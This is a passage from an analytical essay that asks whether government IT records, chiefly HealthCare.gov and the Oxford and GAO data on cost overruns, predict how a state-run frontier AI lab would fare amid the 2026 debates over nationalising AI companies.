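# Do Government IT Records Predict Whether a State Could Run a Machine Learning Research Lab?

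## What is the argument from government IT failures to a state-run AI lab?

People who doubt that a government could build or run an advanced AI developer often point to the many government computer systems that came in late, cost more than planned or did not work. The best-known American case is HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that broke down on its first day, October 1, 2013. The doubters predict that a state that could not launch a website will fail at something far harder.

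A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models that perform at or near the best in the world. Its researchers try out changes to a model's design or the way it learns, mostly in small experiments. They then use a great deal of compute (processing power) for a training run, which is a continuous process that fits the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to data. After that, the lab trains the model further, tests it and releases it to customers. Nobody can specify in advance exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so staff find out by measuring it.

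Government IT delivery differs from machine learning research. Agencies build software or, more often, buy it, and much of it is for transactional services, which let citizens complete a defined task such as enrolling in insurance or filing a tax return. A law or policy sets what the service must do and often the deadline. Officials turn the policy into written requirements, contractors bid for the work and build the system, and the agency opens it to the public. The cost, schedule and results of such projects make up the government IT delivery record. The dispute is over how useful that record is for predicting how a state-run AI lab, meaning a frontier lab that a government owns or directs, would perform.

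### Why nationalisation became a live question in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). At the height of the dispute Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law under which a president can direct private industry for national defence. In March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI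 that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

Soon after, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the big AI companies and put it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund, for the American public. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) backed the plan and argued for going further. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited reports that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, wrote with some scorn that by July President Trump was planning to meet company heads about a government stake, and that OpenAI was reportedly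 discussing one of 5%. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg also objected in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea* (2026), and complained that politicians in both parties had offered little criticism of their own side.

Other writers wanted more than shares. On May 31 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled frontier model and subsidised compute for universities and public agencies, according to the summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed converting failing companies in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman went furthest. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026) described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers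 took the column for a bailout plan, so three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

These proposals require very different amounts of state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. To hold half of a company's stock, the state needs little more than a fund manager, since the company's own staff would still train the models. Klein's public model needs researchers, compute and an organisation that can use both. Doubts about state capacity are therefore a strong objection to a public model but only a weak one to a shareholding, although critics in 2026 tended to raise them against both.

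### The argument in steps

A week after Klein's column, Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the case compactly in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Government is fairly good at handling data and at administering programmes under well-defined rules, such as sending out Social Security cheques. It is not set up to produce commercial services efficiently or quickly.
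2. Its software shows as much. HealthCare.gov failed at launch despite years of preparation. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to get off a programming language that private firms have all but abandoned.
3. An AI model is an extremely sophisticated product, and a public one would have to compete with whatever the rest of the world is producing.
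4. Therefore "a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished."

Nighohossian moves from the second step to the conclusion by asking, rhetorically, how such a government is supposed to build something like AI. This inference works if building AI models is a harder version of building websites, so that a government that fails at websites will also fail at AI. It is much weaker if the two jobs require different abilities.

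The example in the second step is also in some tension with the concession in the first. Deciding who qualifies for subsidised insurance means administering a programme under rules, which is closer to sending Social Security cheques than to selling software. The main example, HealthCare.gov, therefore comes from the kind of work that Nighohossian says government does fairly well. A defender could correctly answer that the rules for HealthCare.gov were far from well defined while contractors were trying to build it. But then the problem was unsettled rules, and the case no longer clearly supports a general verdict on government and technology.

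The Washington Examiner article also makes arguments that do not depend on the IT record. High-end chips are scarce, and the state would have to bid for engineers against some of the richest companies in history. Legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and whoever held power could bias which sources the model treats as reliable. Thierer's main objection, that political decisions would replace competition among firms, is about incentives and does not depend on the IT record either.

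### HealthCare.gov, 2010 to 2014

The Affordable Care Act, which President Obama signed on March 23, 2010, required each state to have a marketplace for private health insurance by January 1, 2014. The federal government had to run the marketplace for any state that declined to set one up, and 36 states ended up using the federal version. The work went to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible for the large public health insurance programmes. The site was a complex transactional service. It had to verify each applicant's identity, check income and citizenship against other agencies' records, determine eligibility for financial help and send the enrolment to an insurer.

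CMS bought nearly all of this from contractors. *Federal Marketplace*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 60 contracts with 33 companies, some of which also served other programmes. CGI Federal built the main marketplace software, QSSI built the account system and Terremark supplied most of the computing capacity. CMS struggled to coordinate the contractors itself.

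The inspector general's office, HHS OIG, later interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a case study published in February 2016, and judged the lack of clear leadership to be the most critical failing. Officials kept changing policy and requirements well into 2013, which used up programming time, and managers grew resistant to bad news. Nobody completed an end-to-end test of the system. On September 26, five days before the launch, testers found that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and CMS asked Terremark to double its capacity in 72 hours. The company rented planes to fetch equipment. CMS leaders never seriously discussed a delay. Some of the people building the site thought the law required the October 1 launch, but it required only that coverage begin by January 1.

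On October 1 some 250,000 people were on the site at once, about five times the number expected, and outages began within two hours. QSSI's account system was also a problem, because every visitor had to pass through it. One official compared it to a one-lane ramp onto a major highway. QSSI had sized it expecting that people could browse plans without an account, but CMS had postponed the browsing tool. Six people chose a plan that day. The total was 248 by the end of the second day, according to the internal notes described in ABC News' *Memo Reveals Only 6 People Signed Up for Obamacare on First Day* (2013). Congress had also failed to fund the government, and a 16-day shutdown that began on launch morning cut key CMS offices to about a third of their staff.

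In TIME's *Obama's Trauma Team*, Steven Brill reports that the rescue started with phone calls, including one on October 11 from Todd Park, the White House's chief technology officer, to Mikey Dickerson, a Google engineer who had worked on Obama's 2012 campaign. A week later, six people met at 7:15 a.m. by the West Wing entrance, and Dickerson joined later by speakerphone. Smith (2023), one of the six, counts three of the seven as government employees and four as outsiders.

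What they found was a project that could not see itself. For a while CNN was the quickest way to learn whether the site was up, one member of the team told HHS OIG. The newcomers, CMS and the contractors set up monitoring, moved operations into one command centre and gave out tasks by skill, whoever the person's employer was. They decided to repair the existing code, since a rebuild would have taken too long. CMS made QSSI the systems integrator, the firm responsible for making the parts work together. In early November the site was working 42% of the time, and by the end of the month more than 90%. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan through it by December 28, and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrolment period in spring 2014. (The figure of over 8 million in the U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov* appears to include the marketplaces that states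 ran themselves.)

Estimates of the cost vary because they count different things. CMS first valued its six key contracts at $464 million, and by early 2014 at $824 million. CGI Federal's contract grew from $58 million to $207 million, partly because CMS added requirements. According to GAO (2014), the audit office of Congress, CMS had committed $840 million to the website and its supporting systems by March 2014. Under its contract with CGI Federal, CMS bore the risk of higher costs, so it paid the company for hours spent fixing defects. CMS withheld about $267,000 of CGI Federal's fee, or roughly 2% of what it paid in fees.

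TIME credits the ad hoc team with saving the site in about a tenth of the time that the original contractors had taken to build one that did not work. This comparison slightly overstates the team's achievement, because they were repairing an existing system alongside the people who had written it. The part that citizens used improved within two months, but the repair was incomplete. In February 2014 the marketplace still could not resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million mismatches in applicants' data. The contracting did not improve either. Accenture replaced CGI Federal in January on a $91 million contract, which had grown to more than $175 million by June with key functions still missing, as GAO (2014) reported.

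Even so, the same government that produced the failure repaired it within months, with the same agency, largely the same code and many of the same programmers. The changes were in who could make decisions, what they could see, and how much they were willing to drop or postpone. One official told the investigators, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge". A sceptic can fairly reply that the repair took a national embarrassment, the president's attention and engineers on loan from private firms, and that no lab can run for years on emergencies. The White House tried to make the method permanent in August 2014 by founding the U.S. Digital Service, with Dickerson at its head. Whether or not that method can last, it is hard to treat "the government" as a contractor with one fixed level of skill when it performed at two such different levels in a single autumn.

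### What each side makes of the case

Advocates of public AI also cite HealthCare.gov. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published through Vanderbilt University in September 2024, the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal call for the government to build public data centres, train models on them and hire the people to do it. They briefly mention "high profile failures like the Affordable Care Act website rollout" among the problems with contracting out, along with high consulting fees and the loss of skill inside agencies. They conclude that government should stop outsourcing its technology, whereas Nighohossian concludes that it should stay out of technology.

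The case partly supports Sitaraman and Pascal. CMS could not tell how badly its contractors were doing, and technically skilled employees might have told it sooner, which is one of the benefits the two claim for in-house staff. But the inspector general ranked the agency's own leadership as its worst failing, and an agency can lead employees just as badly as contractors. The recovery came after CMS gave one contractor more authority and replaced another with a third, not from bringing the work in-house.

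Glenn Lockwood worked in government supercomputing as a contractor before moving to the AI infrastructure business. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he objects that we can learn nothing about leadership in AI from the website, a "generic web service", because AI takes specialised expertise that ordinary IT work does not. This is a bit unfair to Sitaraman and Pascal, who used the website to illustrate contracting and never likened it to AI research. But it is a good objection to the inference from ordinary IT to AI, and it applies more strongly to Nighohossian than to them.

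Lockwood also offers a better comparison, the supercomputing programmes of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which depend heavily on contractors. For example, the government owns and funds Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a company called UT-Battelle manages and staffs it. Lockwood sees decades of success there, which counts against the view that outsourcing makes a government less capable.

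He is still not optimistic about a state-run AI lab, and he considers a head-to-head race with the companies intractable. Pay is one obstacle, but he doubts that money alone would attract strong researchers, who also want a clear mission and colleagues who perform well. He would like to see a government lab use its supercomputer to train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than run a few steps and publish a paper. He also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, which is close to what happened to CMS on the morning of its launch.

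Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold technology from the government over a policy disagreement. Lockwood doubted this and asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. His doubt looks weaker now, because Anthropic came close in 2026 when it insisted on limits to military use.

*One Lesson of Obamacare*, Peter Suderman's 2014 article in Reason, compares the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on HealthCare.gov with the roughly $150 million Apple spent developing the first iPhone. Suderman admits that the comparison is imperfect but concludes that government should avoid projects in which it has to play software developer. He also concedes that military research and development generally goes better, because it happens in a "lab-like environment" where deadlines, specifications and political pressure are often less restrictive. His explanation attributes much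 of the failure to working conditions. If he is right, a state-run AI lab's prospects depend heavily on whether it would be protected from these pressures like a weapons laboratory or subject to them like a flagship domestic programme. The quarrels over data centre sites and trusted sources that Nighohossian predicts are the kind a flagship domestic programme would face.

### Three claims inside one inference

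The step from HealthCare.gov to a failed AI lab bundles together claims that can be true or false separately.

The claim that governments are bad at software is about how often their projects fail, so one famous disaster or rescue cannot settle it. Testing the claim requires looking at a large number of projects and having some idea of how often private organisations fail at work of the same size.

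Calling an AI lab a software project is a claim about the nature of its work. Labs do write a great deal of code, but they are looking for methods that nobody has found yet. HealthCare.gov was different because the law and the agency's rules had already fixed the correct answer for every applicant.

The remaining claim is that whatever caused the failures would also affect a state-run lab, and judging it requires identifying the causes. Some of the causes at CMS were specific to the project, such as a launch date that could not be moved for political reasons and rules that officials were still writing while the programmers worked. Others can affect any government project. A shutdown, for example, sends home public employees who lack funding, whether they process insurance applications or train models.

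The argument does not need all three. If an AI lab is a software project, a state's bad record with software is direct evidence against its ability to run one. If a lab is something else, the record can still be evidence, provided that the causes of the failures are general enough to affect a lab too. Lockwood's rejection of the website comparison therefore does not refute the forecast. He makes much the same forecast himself, citing pay, slow decisions and lapsed budgets.

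## How bad is the government IT record, and compared with what?

Most of the available numbers on how often government and private IT projects go wrong come from a group of Oxford researchers around Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier. Their main measure is the cost overrun ratio, which is a project's actual cost divided by the estimate at the time of approval. A ratio of 1.0 means the project was on budget, and 2.0 means it cost twice the estimate.

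### The typical project and the extreme one

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The data came from freedom-of-information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by GAO and its foreign counterparts, and public bodies' own project documents. The projects had an average budget of $130 million and lasted almost three years on average. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

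However, 18% were extreme outliers, which Budzier and Flyvbjerg defined as projects more than 25% over budget. They chose that threshold because most risk models assume a bell curve, under which fewer than 1% of projects would exceed it. The median outlier ran 130% over budget and 41% late. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports a similar pattern in an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects, where the average overrun was only 27% but one project in six overran by 200% on average.

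Budzier and Flyvbjerg put only 31% of public projects in the normal range, and the figures for the "typical" project describe that group. They called another 51% "starved" because governments had cut their budgets by about 75%. A starved project presumably delivers much less than planned, yet its cost ratio looks excellent. The cuts came between about 2009 and 2012, when many governments were short of money, so 51% may be unusually high. Still, these projects were more likely to lose most of their funding than to run far over budget.

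A later study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), also covers private projects. It uses data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from 104 US government agencies, through freedom-of-information requests for the budget forms that agencies have to file, and the rest came from 872 firms. Among the 4,677 projects with usable cost data, overruns and underruns were about equally common. The median ratio of actual cost to budget was 1.0 for public projects and 0.9 for private ones, so the middle project in each sector roughly kept to its budget. The means were much higher, at 2.1 and 1.4. The public mean could be that far above the median only if a minority of projects overran enormously.

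### Why averages and famous failures are poor guides

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to that minority, the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 11% of those with cost data. In a power law, the probability density at a ratio x, here of actual to estimated cost, is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power, in this case about −2.3. The share of these projects with a ratio above x is therefore (x/2) to the power of −1.3.

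Under this formula, about 40% of the projects that double their budget reach four times the estimate, 12% reach ten times and 5% reach twenty times. Statisticians call this a fat tail, because a bell curve would have almost no overruns that large. Among projects that at least double their budget, the median cost is about 3.4 times the estimate and the mean is nearly nine times. Overruns beyond ten times the budget were even more common among the real projects than the formula implies.

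With an exponent below 3 the variance is infinite, so in practice a single project can move the average of a large sample. The biggest overrun in the dataset was on a small private-sector job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one job accounts for roughly two fifths of the average overrun across the 1,748 private projects. Any comparison of the public and private means therefore depends on a few extreme cases on each side.

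Famous failures are even less useful, because the worst overrun an organisation should expect grows with the number of projects it runs. In a power law with this exponent, it grows roughly as the number of projects to the power of 0.77. An organisation with ten times as many projects should therefore expect its worst overrun to be nearly six times as large, even if it manages each project equally well. The US federal government runs far more IT projects than nearly any single firm, so its worst overruns would be larger than a typical company's even if its managers were just as good. HealthCare.gov was not extreme by cost, since its six key contracts grew to about 1.8 times their initial value, which is below the tail of the distribution.

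Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between the parts of a system. When one component goes wrong, the components that depend on it need rework too. They simulated a system of 300 components 5,000 times. In each run, one randomly chosen component overran and passed its overrun on to everything connected to it. The results also fitted a power law, with an exponent of 2.5.

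The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The simulated power law begins at about 29 times the budget, whereas the real one begins at twice, and the researchers did not test the idea on actual projects. If they are right, the risk of a catastrophe depends heavily on how much the system's parts depend on each other, whoever owns it.

### Public projects against private ones

The consulting firm McKinsey later worked with Oxford Global Projects to compare more than 6,000 public and private projects completed between 2001 and 2017. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* gives a less favorable picture of government projects than the medians above.

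| Measure | Public | Private | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost overrun ratio | 1.0 | 0.9 | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Mean cost overrun ratio | 2.1 | 1.4 | Flyvbjerg and colleagues |
| Finished late | over 80% | about half | McKinsey |
| Went over budget | nearly half | about a third | McKinsey |
| At least doubled the budget | 14% | 7% | McKinsey |
| Overran by 400% | 4% | 1% | McKinsey |
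| Average length | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | McKinsey |

McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so it gains when clients think their projects are in trouble. Its comparison is also not an independent check on the Oxford papers, because McKinsey supported the 2012 study and describes the later database as an expansion of joint research from 2011 and 2012. McKinsey reports that the average overrun is nearly three times higher in the public sector. The 2022 means give about the same ratio (110% against 40%), but the two studies probably share many projects.

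McKinsey's claim that only one IT project in 200 delivers its intended benefits on time and within budget is somewhat suspect. According to the article, 59% of projects kept to their budget and 47% to their schedule, but only one in 14 did both. If these figures all describe the same set of projects, nearly nine in ten of those that kept to their budget were late. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that cost and schedule performance tend to go together. McKinsey may have calculated the shares from different subsets, since schedule data are much scarcer than cost data. Only 962 projects in the 2022 study had schedule data.

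*Mitigating risk in IT megaprojects*, a McKinsey article about projects above $15 million, reported a much larger gap between the sectors. It cited McKinsey's earlier research with Oxford to claim that public IT projects were six times as likely to overrun their budgets as comparable private ones. In the later and larger comparison, public projects are only about one and a half times as likely to do so. Anyone who still quotes the factor of six should say which kind of project it applies to and why the newer figure is so much lower.

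Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tails of the federal projects and those from firms (p = 0.648). If the tails were the same, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 65% of the time. This does not quite contradict McKinsey, because the test compares how quickly overruns thin out within the tail, not how many projects reach it. Governments could well double their budgets twice as often as firms do, and the overruns beyond that point could still thin out at about the same rate. McKinsey's own figures suggest a somewhat larger difference, because two in seven of the public projects that doubled their budget went on to overrun by 400%, against one in seven of the private ones. But the private share is calculated from a figure rounded to 1%, which is too imprecise to rely on.

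In its earlier article, McKinsey attributed the gap to the length of public projects and said each extra year added 15% to the overrun. Budzier and Flyvbjerg put the effect at 4.2 percentage points a year. The 2022 study found no significant difference between short, medium and long projects. McKinsey later reported that overruns grow with length in the public sector but not in the private sector. Longer projects give ministers, laws and staff more time to change, but it is still unclear whether that explains much of the gap.

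### What the comparison leaves out

Several weaknesses in the data probably flatter private firms. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for their records and only 29 agreed, some of them consultancies and software suppliers that passed on data about their clients' projects. Firms that track their projects and are willing to show the results are likely to be better at running them. Federal agencies had no such choice, because the law required them to release the forms. (They did fill in the forms themselves, which gives them some room to look better than they were.)

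The 2022 dataset also leaves out cancelled projects. McKinsey notes that most private companies have procedures for stopping a failing project, whereas many public bodies have no explicit rules for this. The sample therefore omits a private project cancelled when its costs have doubled, but includes a public one that continues to five times its budget. Governments do sometimes cancel projects. In 1996 Britain's benefits agency and its post office network awarded a £1 billion contract to change how 17 million people collected their benefits, then abandoned it three years later, when it was forecast to launch three years late and 30% over budget. Nobody knows how the comparison would look with every abandoned project included, but firms would probably lose some of their lead.

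Outside these datasets the bias is stronger, because private failures are easier to hide. In 2015 Robert Charette, a risk consultant, surveyed the IT failures he had covered over ten years of reporting, and most were government projects. He explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Making of "Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures"* that governments have to account for their failures in public, while private companies "tend to bury" theirs. Some private failures are too large to hide. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention the American retailer Kmart and the British firm Auto Windscreens, which went bankrupt partly because of IT projects, and the head of TSB Bank, who lost his job over one.

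These cost comparisons may also make governments look better than they are, because they do not measure whether the systems work. A cost ratio shows only whether the final cost matched the estimate, which is itself a product of bargaining inside the organisation. According to McKinsey, virtually none of the public projects in its database measured their benefits after completion. A government could match private firms on cost and still get much less for its money, and these studies would not show it.

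Overall, public IT projects do seem to go wrong more often than private ones. They are perhaps twice as likely to double their budgets, though the gap is rather smaller if the private sample overstates how well companies do, as it appears to. This is a real handicap, but the state is far from failing nearly every time, since about half of public projects stay within budget.

### IT compared with other kinds of project

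*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT cost overruns have the fattest tail. Percival, who writes a newsletter on change in government, gives the main figures. Of the 11,011 projects, 5,360 were IT, and only about 41% of these went over budget, among the lowest shares of any type. Nuclear power projects went over budget 97% of the time, and every Olympic Games in the data did. But 18% of IT projects went over budget by more than half, and their average overrun was 453%.

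The tail parameter for IT was 0.92, and a value of 1 or below means that there is no finite average. The 2022 paper's exponent of 2.3 is equivalent to 1.3 on this scale, so the newer estimate implies an even fatter tail. The ranking matters more than the exact value, which shifts with where researchers decide the tail begins. If IT is unusually risky for everyone who attempts it, then some of the government's bad reputation in technology comes from the kind of work, and any large organisation that did as much of it would share that part of the reputation.

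It is less clear why IT is so risky. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that too many systems are bespoke and that sponsors rush their decisions, though they do not claim to have proved either. The 2012 data on public projects do not fit the first explanation well, because about a quarter of the projects that bought standard software became extreme outliers, compared with 18% of bespoke projects.

### Federal IT in 2025 and 2026

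The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) repeats what GAO has reported for decades, that these investments "too frequently fail" or come in late and over budget. GAO put IT acquisition and management on its high-risk list in 2015, and it was still there in July 2026. As of January 2025, agencies had yet to carry out 463 of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made on the subject since 2010.

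In June 2025 GAO reviewed 24 large business systems at the Department of Defense, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. Twelve of the programmes reported cost increases, with a median of $173.5 million, and seven reported delays, with a median of 15 months. The proportion with cost increases, one half, is close to McKinsey's figure for the public sector as a whole.

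For 2025, the 24 largest agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). That figure includes new systems already in use, so it is not the share spent on outdated technology, though people often quote it that way. Nobody knows how much goes to old systems, because the White House budget office does not require agencies to report it.

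Governments do run outdated systems. The 11 US federal systems that GAO identified as most in need of replacement were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of ten similar systems that GAO identified in 2019. ITPro's *US government urged to overhaul outdated technology* cites a finding that more than a quarter of the digital services in UK government departments were also outdated and cost three to four times as much to maintain as they should.

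Congress created a fund for IT modernisation in 2017, and by June 2025 it had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects. GAO reports that 24 of them are expected to save a combined $1.06 billion, and that 11 have so far saved $13.5 million in total. Many of the savings are not due until later, so it is too early to judge the fund, but the results so far suggest that money alone replaces old systems slowly.

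### Whose performance does the record measure?

Contractors build most of these systems. A reliable current figure for their share is hard to find, so this claim rests on well-documented cases, such as the 33 companies behind HealthCare.gov, and on how auditors treat the subject. GAO now calls its high-risk area "Improving IT Acquisitions and Management", and most of the faults it lists are agencies' failures as customers, such as poor planning, poorly defined requirements and too little supervision of the work.

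Some of the failures are basic. GAO asked nine agencies about their five most widely used software licences, and none could fully say whether it had bought too many or too few. The law requires agencies to review IT investments that stay at high risk for a year. Of eight agencies with such investments, five held no review and three held reviews that did not meet the legal requirements. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the White House budget office has stopped holding its own required reviews of agencies' IT, citing a lack of resources. This fits McKinsey's observation that public bodies are slow to stop failing projects.

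A contractor can also deliver what the contract asks for and still leave the agency with a system it cannot use. *Reducing IT Project Risk* (Jaquith, 2025), a set of slides for Michigan legislators, cites a finding that 46% of a group of military systems, which cost $35 billion in total, met their written specifications but failed to meet real needs. This figure is second-hand and may be unreliable. The same slides repeat a Standish Group claim that only 11% of government software contracts above $6 million succeed, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg reject that firm's surveys as opaque and discredited. But better-documented cases show the same problem of systems that meet the contract and not the need.

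The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to modernise its health records since 2001. It abandoned three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow delivery. For the fourth, which began in 2017, it bought a commercial system. Five medical centres were using the system by 2022, but the department stopped the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system did not meet their expectations. In December 2024 the department announced that the rollout would resume. GAO reported in March 2025 that users at the first five sites were still generally dissatisfied. The department had changed both its approach and its product, but it still had trouble delivering a working system that met hospitals' needs.

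If public IT projects go wrong more often than private ones, contractors alone cannot explain the gap, because private firms hire contractors too. The 29 organisations that gave data to Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported on projects for 872 firms, so most of those firms must have entered the study as clients. The likelier causes are how governments specify, buy and supervise projects, and the laws and budgets that change while the work is under way.

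This both weakens and supports the argument against a state-run AI lab. A lab whose own staff design and train its models would not have to write a specification for a contractor and wait years to see the result. But it would still need managers who know what they want, notice when a project is failing and are allowed to stop it, and GAO's reports describe a government that is often weak at this. The reports contain much less evidence about how well public employees write software themselves. The Oxford data include each project's client, type, cost and schedule, but not whether the client's own staff or a contractor built the system.

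## When does a record on one kind of task predict another?

Using the IT record to forecast how a state-run AI lab would perform treats the lab as another case of the same kind. In reference class forecasting, analysts choose a group of similar past cases (the reference class), find out how those went and place the new case in that distribution. If 14% of the past projects doubled their budgets, the forecast starts with a 14% chance that the new one will, whatever its managers believe. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes this statistically as moving the original best guess towards the class average and widening the range of likely outcomes to match.

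The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who called it taking the outside view. The inside view is a forecast built from the details of the case at hand. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells how Kahneman learned the difference himself. He and several colleagues planned to write a textbook and agreed that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the one member with much experience of textbooks how long such projects usually took. That colleague could not recall any that had taken less than seven years, and about 40% had never been finished. The group thought this forecast seemed unreal and carried on, and they finished the book eight years later.

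### Three classes, three forecasts

Kahneman's group had an obvious reference class in other textbook projects, which are much alike, but a state-run AI lab could reasonably be placed in several.

Government software projects have the largest record, with thousands documented. Based on that record, the lab would have roughly even odds of staying within budget and a small chance of an enormous overrun. The record can't be used to predict whether the lab's models would be any good, because hardly anyone measured whether the IT systems were.

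Government research, such as the work of weapons laboratories and supercomputing centres, is closer than government IT to what a frontier lab does, and it has a better reputation. But research programmes rarely start with a fixed product and an approved cost, so it is harder to say which of them failed, and people tend to remember the successes.

New frontier labs do the work most similar to that of a state research lab, but they are few and recent, and nearly all are private. Judging by their record, any newcomer has a low chance of becoming one of the leading labs, since only a few can be near the best at one time. They provide very little evidence about what state ownership would change.

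*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) describes a basic conflict in reference class forecasting. A class needs many members to give a reliable distribution, but the more closely they must resemble the new case, the fewer there are. Choosing well "involves both art and science", according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). A skeptic and an advocate of public AI could therefore both follow the method faithfully and each get the forecast they wanted.

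One way to limit that freedom is to break the project into parts that have direct analogues. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues recommend this in *The Uniqueness Trap*, a version of their research for managers, when the whole project has no direct analogue. A frontier lab has to buy compute, hire researchers, run experiments and keep a service online for its users. Governments have done all of these before, and their IT record is a sensible reference class for keeping a service online. But the parts depend on each other, so a lab that hires well will still fail if it cannot get chips.

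A distant class can also serve as a lower limit. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much the cost of closing the country's nuclear plants might exceed the estimate, when no country had closed a whole fleet on purpose. The official's consultants had put the risk below the usual figure for roads and railways, which made no sense because people have built roads for centuries. So the official used the transport figures as a minimum for the true risk, and this became national policy.

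Skeptics of public AI could similarly argue that a state that overruns on websites will overrun at least as badly on something newer and harder. This is a fair starting point for predicting costs and deadlines, but a much worse guide to the quality of the research, because the Swedish argument compared only cost risk across two kinds of construction and engineering work. To extend it to research quality, a skeptic would have to show that good research needs everything that good IT delivery needs, and more.

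### The trouble with saying that AI is different

In their 2012 paper on public projects, the Oxford researchers Budzier and Flyvbjerg reported that projects whose own people described them as unique were three times as likely to become extreme outliers on cost. This is good reason to distrust the argument that IT records don't predict how a state would handle AI because AI is unlike anything governments have done before.

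They gave that result a single sentence, but the 2024 study examined the question in more detail. The researchers asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects, from 34 organisations, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Answers ran from 1 to 10. Each extra point went with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The researchers' model put the risk of an overrun of 76% or more at 1% for projects rated 1 and at 37% for those rated 10. (The coefficients printed in the paper imply about 30% for the top rating, which is still a very large gap.)

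Flyvbjerg and colleagues then checked the 59 projects that had scored 7 or higher against a larger database. For each one, they found a similar earlier or simultaneous project in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. The company already ran that package at nearly 1,000 other sites, but the manager had never seen it used in that country. Even the leaders of the Apollo programme denied that their work was exceptional, insisting that the basic knowledge and technology already existed.

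The managers in the study gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The researchers consider this unlikely but say they cannot rule it out statistically. *The Uniqueness Trap* omits this caveat and calls uniqueness bias the cause of the overruns. Only six of the 219 projects were public, and the uniqueness ratings had no significant link with delays. Every project rated highly unique turned out to have a precedent, so the data cannot show how a project without one would go.

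Still, anyone who dismisses the IT record merely by saying that AI is different is making the Czech manager's argument, and those who make it have a poor track record. The finding does not show that IT is the right reference class. Someone who argues that a lab would resemble a weapons laboratory more than a benefits website is also taking the outside view, but they should provide the same evidence as the doubters, a list of past cases that includes the failures.

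### Is state capacity one ability or many?

The choice of class would matter much less if governments had a single general level of competence. Any large record could then be used to predict performance on other tasks, and the IT record is one of the largest. The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave reasons to expect at least some common factor in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*.

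Wilson compared the Registry of Motor Vehicles office in Watertown, Massachusetts, with a nearby McDonald's. The Registry had long queues and brusque clerks, while the restaurant was quick and polite. Red tape could not explain the difference, because McDonald's had a 600-page operations manual that specified even the thickness of the french fries. The quality of the staff could not explain it either, because the Registry employed adults and paid them more than the restaurant paid its teenagers.

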